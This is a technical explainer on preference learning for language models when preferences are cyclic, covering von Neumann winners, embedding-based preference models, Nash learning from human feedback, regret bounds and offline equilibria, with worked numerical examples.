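Real votes may not follow the same link function for every pair. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same chatbot are more decisive than votes between unrelated chatbots with the same difference in score. That suggests a steeper link for similar options, although those votes pool many prompts. Kallus points out that much depends on the common link. If each pair can have its own link, and we assume only that the better answer wins more than half the time, comparisons generally show which answer is better but not by how much.

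## Learning when preferences run in cycles

Even when the link function is unknown, each option has a reward, so at least one option is best. But no option in a preference cycle is best, because each loses to another. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. A learner that always switches to whatever beats its current choice keeps moving from A to C to B and back to A.

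Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, avoid this by letting the learner choose at random. A *von Neumann winner* is a mixture of options that no single option beats more than half the time. In the example, it plays A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/2. Its chance of beating B is

$$\tfrac16 \times 0.8 + \tfrac13 \times 0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 0.4 = 0.5,$$

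and the same calculation gives 0.5 against A and against C. In a cycle of three, each option's weight is proportional to the margin over one half in the duel between the other two. Those margins are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 here. A has the most decisive win but the smallest weight, because a little of A is enough to make up for the duels that C loses to B.

### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

Suppose two players each choose a mixture of options without seeing the other's choice, and a person compares one draw from each mixture. The first player's payoff is $M(a,b) = P(a \succ b) - 1/2$, averaged over the draws, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this game has a value $v$, meaning that the first player has a mixture that earns at least $v$ whatever the second player chooses, and the second has a mixture that holds the first to at most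 $v$.

Because $M(b,a) = -M(a,b)$, the two players are in the same position. If $v$ were not zero, one player could guarantee a positive payoff, and so could the other by copying that player's mixture. The payoffs cannot both be positive because they sum to zero, so $v = 0$. The first player's mixture therefore wins at least half the time against every option. When both players use it, neither can gain by changing, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*. The proof does not require preferences to be transitive.

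If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner, and no randomness is needed. Dudík and colleagues point out that adding copies of an option doesn't affect the von Neumann winner. Copies can, however, change the Borda and Copeland winners. In the example, A and C tie for the highest Borda score, at 0.55. Adding a copy of B puts A ahead of C by 0.63 to 0.50, while adding a copy of C puts C ahead by 0.53 to 0.47. With a copy of B, the von Neumann winner just divides B's probability of 1/3 between the two copies.

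"Contextual Dueling Bandits" treats each policy as an option and looks for a mixture of policies. Its simplest algorithm runs two bandit algorithms against each other, as in Sparring, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies. The paper's two other algorithms take time that grows only with the logarithm of that number, provided a separate program can find the policy with the lowest cost on a given set of examples.

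### Scoring pairs with embeddings

Finding the mixture requires preference probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared. A reward model can't represent a cycle, so developers sometimes train a language model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one wins. This *general preference model* can represent any pattern of preferences, but it has to process every pair separately, and its prediction may change if the answers are given in the opposite order.

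Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead give each answer a vector, called an embedding, and compute the score of a pair from the two vectors. With two coordinates per answer, the preference probability is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1).$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score (the product is *skew-symmetric*), so the two probabilities sum to 1. The language model needs to process each answer only once, as with a reward model.

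If we draw the vectors as arrows, $a$ beats $b$ when $b$ lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from $a$. Three arrows spread around a circle can therefore form a cycle. The vectors $(1, 0)$ for A, $(0, 1.39)$ for B and $(-0.29, -0.85)$ for C reproduce the win rates of 80%, 60% and 70%. Bradley–Terry is the special case where the first coordinate is the reward and the second is always 1. All the arrows then point into the same half of the plane, which rules out a cycle. Longer embeddings sum several such scores, and $2K$ coordinates are enough for any preference matrix of $K$ options that has no probabilities of 0 or 1.

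Zhang and colleagues' model was almost always right on data they built to contain cycles, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Their model also beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, and language models trained with it scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0. But each RewardBench item is a single pair of answers, which can't contain a cycle, so the improvement on RewardBench must come from something other than modeling cycles. Human votes on chatbots and image generators gave only weak evidence that cycles are common.

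Two coordinates aren't enough for an option that beats every member of a cycle. All the members would have to lie within half a turn of it, and arrows that close together can't form a cycle. One of the Arena matrices for image generators has this structure, with A ahead of three rivals that beat one another in a circle. More coordinates help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of them, some cycle leaves no room for an option that beats all its members. They add an ordinary reward to the score,

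$$s(a,b) = r(a) - r(b) + v_a^\top W v_b,$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the embeddings and $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix. A high enough reward then puts an option ahead of any cycle. On RewardBench 2, this hybrid did better than both the Bradley–Terry model and the embedding model, with a gain of 1.23% for the small model Gemma-2B-it.

### Learning by playing against oneself

Once the learner can estimate preferences, it has to find the equilibrium. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods that do this by having the policy compete with itself or a modified version of itself.

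*Self-play preference optimisation*, by Swamy and colleagues, uses a single learner. In round $t$, each option earns a reward equal to its chance of beating the current policy $\pi_t$. The learner updates the policy with a *no-regret* algorithm, whose total reward falls short of the best fixed option's by at most some $R(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$. Any policy beats itself exactly half the time, so the learner's total reward is $T/2$. For every option $a$, this gives

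$$\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(a \succ \pi_t) \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{R(T)}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is the chance that $a$ beats the policy from a randomly chosen round, so the average policy approaches a von Neumann winner. Hedge, an algorithm that multiplies each option's probability by an exponential function of its reward, has $R(T) \le \sqrt{T \log K / 2}$. With three options and exact win rates, this bound means that no option beats the average policy more than 52.3% of the time after 1,000 rounds.

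However, the latest policy may keep cycling, and averaging neural networks is awkward because the developer has to store many versions or train a new network to imitate them.

*Nash learning from human feedback*, by Munos and colleagues, makes the latest policy converge by adding a KL penalty for both players. Before each update, it moves the policy slightly towards the reference policy by forming the mixture

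$$\tilde\pi_t(a) \propto \pi_t(a)^{1 - \eta\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)^{\eta\beta},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It then raises the probabilities of options that do well against this mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \tilde\pi_t(a)\, e^{\eta P(a \succ \tilde\pi_t)}.$$

Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence from the equilibrium $\pi^*$ to $\pi_t$, that is, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t)$. With exact win rates,

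$$D_{t+1} \le (1 - \eta\beta)\, D_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Moving towards the reference shrinks the divergence by a fixed proportion. The preference term doesn't offset this, because the equilibrium policy does at least as well as any opponent once the penalties are counted. Only the finite step size adds an error. If the steps shrink as $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$, then the divergence $D_T$ is at most $1/(2\beta^2(T+1))$. This bound falls to 0.01 after about 5,000 updates at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 500,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

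The penalty also changes the equilibrium. In the example, if the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities become 28%, 24% and 48%, compared with 17%, 33% and 50% for the von Neumann winner. C beats the penalized policy 53% of the time.

### When the learner has to discover the preferences

These guarantees assume the win rates are known. In practice, a learner has to collect comparisons, and its policy determines which answers people see. Nan and colleagues study INPO, a popular method that imitates an update of this kind but draws new answers only from its current policy. In their worst case, the gap between the policy and the equilibrium stays above a constant until the number of samples is exponential in $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, there is at least a 90% chance that about 1.8 billion samples aren't enough.

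The algorithm ENPO adds an explorer, a second policy that looks for opponents about which the data still provide little information. ENPO also keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, without an exponential dependence on $1/\beta$, but in each round it re-estimates the win rates of all earlier answers against the new policy, so a hundred rounds can take about 26 million comparisons. A variant, BENPO, achieves regret of order $\log T/\beta$, but it must solve the estimated game exactly in every round.

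Nan and colleagues tested a lighter version, DENPO, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows win rates after three iterations.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO, which assumes a reward | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default settings | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| DENPO, default settings | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| INPO, steps eight times larger | 26.8% | 17.7% |
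| DENPO, steps eight times larger | 47.9% | 55.1% |

At the default settings, DENPO does about as well as INPO. Its advantage is that it tolerates larger steps. INPO also improves on the initial model at $\beta = 0.0025$, where the worst-case theorem doesn't guarantee success until after an extremely large number of rounds. These results provide little evidence about cycles, because a reward model supplied all the training comparisons. The preferences therefore had a latent reward, and the game-based methods did well for some reason other than handling cycles.

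### Regret under bilinear preferences

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove sharper bounds by assuming a simple form for the preferences. Each answer has a known vector $\phi$ of $d$ features, of length at most 1, and

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\phi(x,a)^\top \Theta\, \phi(x,b)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix. This is the embedding model with fixed features and a matrix to learn, as the linear contextual bandit is the Bradley–Terry model with fixed features and weights to learn.

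Suppose the learner has an estimate $\hat\Theta$ and plays the equilibrium of the corresponding regularised game. Let its *equilibrium gap* be how far it falls short of one half against its strongest opponent, penalties included. For the logistic link and a KL penalty, Lee and colleagues' bound becomes

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac14\left(\frac{1}{2\beta} + 1\right) \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \hat\pi}\big\|(\Theta - \hat\Theta)\phi\big\|^2.$$

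At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 gives a gap of at most 0.00015, and halving the error divides this bound by four. Without a penalty, the corresponding bound is about 0.0025, and halving the error only halves it.

The error in $\hat\Theta$ appears squared because of symmetry. Under any skew-symmetric matrix, even an inaccurate one, a policy beats itself half the time, so the error matters only to the extent that the strongest opponent differs from the learner's policy. Because the penalty discourages large differences, a strong opponent can be far from the learner's policy only if the gap is already large. Together, these two facts give the square. The argument works for any penalty with enough curvature, whereas earlier proofs of fast rates used the exact formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

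The algorithm is greedy. One answer comes from the equilibrium policy for the current estimate, and the other from a fixed exploration policy. The exploration policy has to satisfy a coverage condition, which requires that its answers vary in every direction of the feature space. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ must be at least some $C_{\min} > 0$. The total gap over $T$ rounds is then at most of order

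$$\min\left\{\frac{\kappa\, d^4 (\log T)^2}{\beta\, C_{\min}},\;\; d^2 \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, T}{C_{\min}}}\, \log T\right\}.$$

As with rewards, the penalty makes logarithmic growth possible. An earlier analysis of greedy sampling with KL penalties needs no coverage condition, but its bound grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. Lee and colleagues replace this exponential factor with $1/C_{\min}$, which is at least $d$.

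The bound is still very large. With ten features, $\beta = 0.1$ and the most favourable values of $\kappa$ and $C_{\min}$, it allows an average gap of more than 1/2 until about 660 million rounds, ignoring constants. Like SE-POPO's guarantee, it ignores the quality of the second answer in each pair.

If $\Theta$ has low rank $2r$, so that a few patterns explain most preferences, a learner can explore first and then commit to one policy. Its bound is of order $\kappa\sqrt{rT/\beta}/C_{\min}^2$. The number of features $d$ now appears directly only in a logarithm, but $1/C_{\min}^2$ is at least $d^2$.

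### Equilibria from fixed datasets

A fixed dataset has to cover more pairs when preferences are treated as a game than when they come from a latent reward. Suppose people preferred A to B with odds of 4 to 1 and B to C with odds of 1.5 to 1, but never compared A with C. Under Bradley–Terry, these odds multiply to 6 to 1, so A should beat C 86% of the time. Without a latent reward, the two known win rates don't determine the third. If A beats C, the right policy always plays A, but if C beats A 70% of the time, it plays A only one time in six.

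The usual condition is *unilateral coverage*, which means the data must cover every pair of policies that includes the equilibrium policy. For an ordinary reward, a pessimistic learner needs coverage of only the best policy.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove that under unilateral coverage, a learner can fit the preferences by least squares and play the equilibrium of the fitted, KL-regularised game without judging policies by their worst case. With $n$ comparisons, the equilibrium gap shrinks as $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, while earlier pessimistic methods guaranteed only $1/\sqrt n$. Approximating the equilibrium with $T$ rounds of self-play, rather than solving the game exactly, adds an error of order $1/\sqrt T$.

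Chen and Zhang (2026) argue in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* that unilateral coverage is circular, because a developer has to know the equilibrium to check whether the data are good enough to find it. They instead require coverage of pairs in which one side plays the reference policy, a condition the developer can check because that policy is known. The rate is still $1/n$, and the result extends to several players with different goals. However, the bound gains a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ for two players, about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$, so the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong.

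### Long tasks

In a task with many steps, a policy that competes for preferences might benefit from remembering everything that has happened. It would then be far harder to compute and store. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, identify a setting in which memory doesn't help. A *Markov decision contest* is a Markov decision process with a preference margin $M$ between any two state-action pairs in place of a reward. Let $x^\pi(s,a)$ be the long-run share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose we draw one state-action pair $z$ from the shares of $\pi$ and another, $z'$, from those of a rival policy $\mu$. Then $\pi$ is optimal if, for every rival,

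$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim x^\pi,\; z' \sim x^\mu}\big[M(z, z')\big] \ge 0.$$

The score depends only on these shares of time. The proof assumes that no policy can get trapped in different parts of the environment depending on where it starts. Under this assumption, a *stationary* policy, which depends only on the current state, can achieve any shares that a policy with memory can. So some stationary policy is optimal, though it may have to randomise.

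The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but the possible shares of time satisfy only one linear equation per state. With 100 states and four actions, there are about $10^{60}$ deterministic policies, but a linear program with 501 variables and 901 constraints finds an optimal policy exactly. For larger problems, Hedged Policy Iteration runs the Hedge algorithm in every state and returns a policy with the average shares of time. After $N$ iterations with $A$ actions, the policy's gap is at most of order $\tau\sqrt{\log A/N}$, where $\tau$ is larger if policies take longer to settle into their long-run behaviour.

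These results treat the margins as known and assume that a preference between two long runs is the average of preferences between single steps, which doesn't fit someone who judges a run by its ending. Colaço Carr and colleagues compared their algorithm with self-play preference optimisation on 13 simulated robot tasks of up to 2,048 steps, only two of which had cyclic preferences. They conclude that their algorithm learns significantly more efficiently because its confidence interval was above or overlapped the other's in 12 of the 13 tasks. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of an advantage, so that count alone doesn't establish the conclusion.

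### The cost of dropping the reward

When a simple model is correct, a more flexible one needs more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with $K$ answers whose preferences follow a reward $r$, with $P(a \succ b) = 1/2 + r(a) - r(b)$. People compare every pair $n$ times. One estimator uses each pair's own win rate. The other estimates each answer's reward by averaging its results against all the others, then computes the preference probabilities from these rewards.

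Both bounds apply to the largest error over all pairs, since training may push a policy toward whichever pair has the largest model error. The bound for separate win rates is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt K$. With 100 answers and 100 comparisons per pair, the bounds at 95% confidence are 0.25 for separate win rates and 0.04 for rewards. Separate win rates would need about 37 times as many comparisons to match the bound for rewards.

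The example compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that every general preference model needs more data. An embedding model also shares information between pairs, so the amount of data it needs is probably in between. If preferences run in a cycle, the reward estimator has an error that more data can't remove. In the earlier cycle where every win rate was 70%, a reward model fitted to balanced data predicted 50% for every pair, an error of 20 percentage points. Estimating each pair's win rate separately gives a standard error of about 5 points after 100 comparisons of that pair.

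Errors in the preference model also weaken the guarantee that no opponent beats the equilibrium policy. Formenti and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Nash learning and had another language model judge its answers to 500 new prompts. The Nash-trained model lost about 55% of comparisons to each of two policies trained in a different game, in which the second player sees the first player's answer before replying. The guarantee covers only the preferences of the model used in training, and the judge's may have been different. The policy also may not have reached the equilibrium, since training lasted only 63 updates.

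### Is a random answer what people want?

The von Neumann winner is a mixture of answers, but each user sees only one answer drawn from it. In the example, one user in six receives A, although people prefer C to A 70% of the time. The winner's guarantee holds on average over the random draw, not for each answer drawn. Chatbots already vary their wording at random, and such variation hardly matters for a dinner suggestion. It is harder to accept when two patients ask the same question and receive different medical advice.

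A developer who wants a fixed answer could choose the option whose worst matchup is the least bad. This is C, which loses to B 60% of the time, whereas A loses to C 70% of the time and B loses to A 80% of the time. C is also the first player's best choice when there is no penalty and the opponent sees the answer before replying. But the developer has to accept that most people would prefer B to C.

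The case for randomising comes from voting theory, where the von Neumann winner is known as a *maximal lottery*. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Brandl and colleagues that it is the only solution concept satisfying two conditions:

- *Population-consistency*: if two separate groups of people would each accept the same mixture, the combined group should accept it too.
- *Composition-consistency*: replacing an option with several variants of it should leave the other options' probabilities unchanged, and the choice among the variants should depend only on how they compare with one another.

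The first condition holds because the combined group's win rates are an average of the two groups' win rates, so a mixture that wins at least half the time in each group also does so in the combined group. The second condition extends the earlier argument about exact copies to variants that differ from one another.

Neither condition depends on how strongly people feel. In the earlier dinner example, a fifth of people are allergic to peanuts, but peanut curry beats both other dinners and is therefore the Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery selects it with certainty, so everyone is served it, including the people who are allergic.
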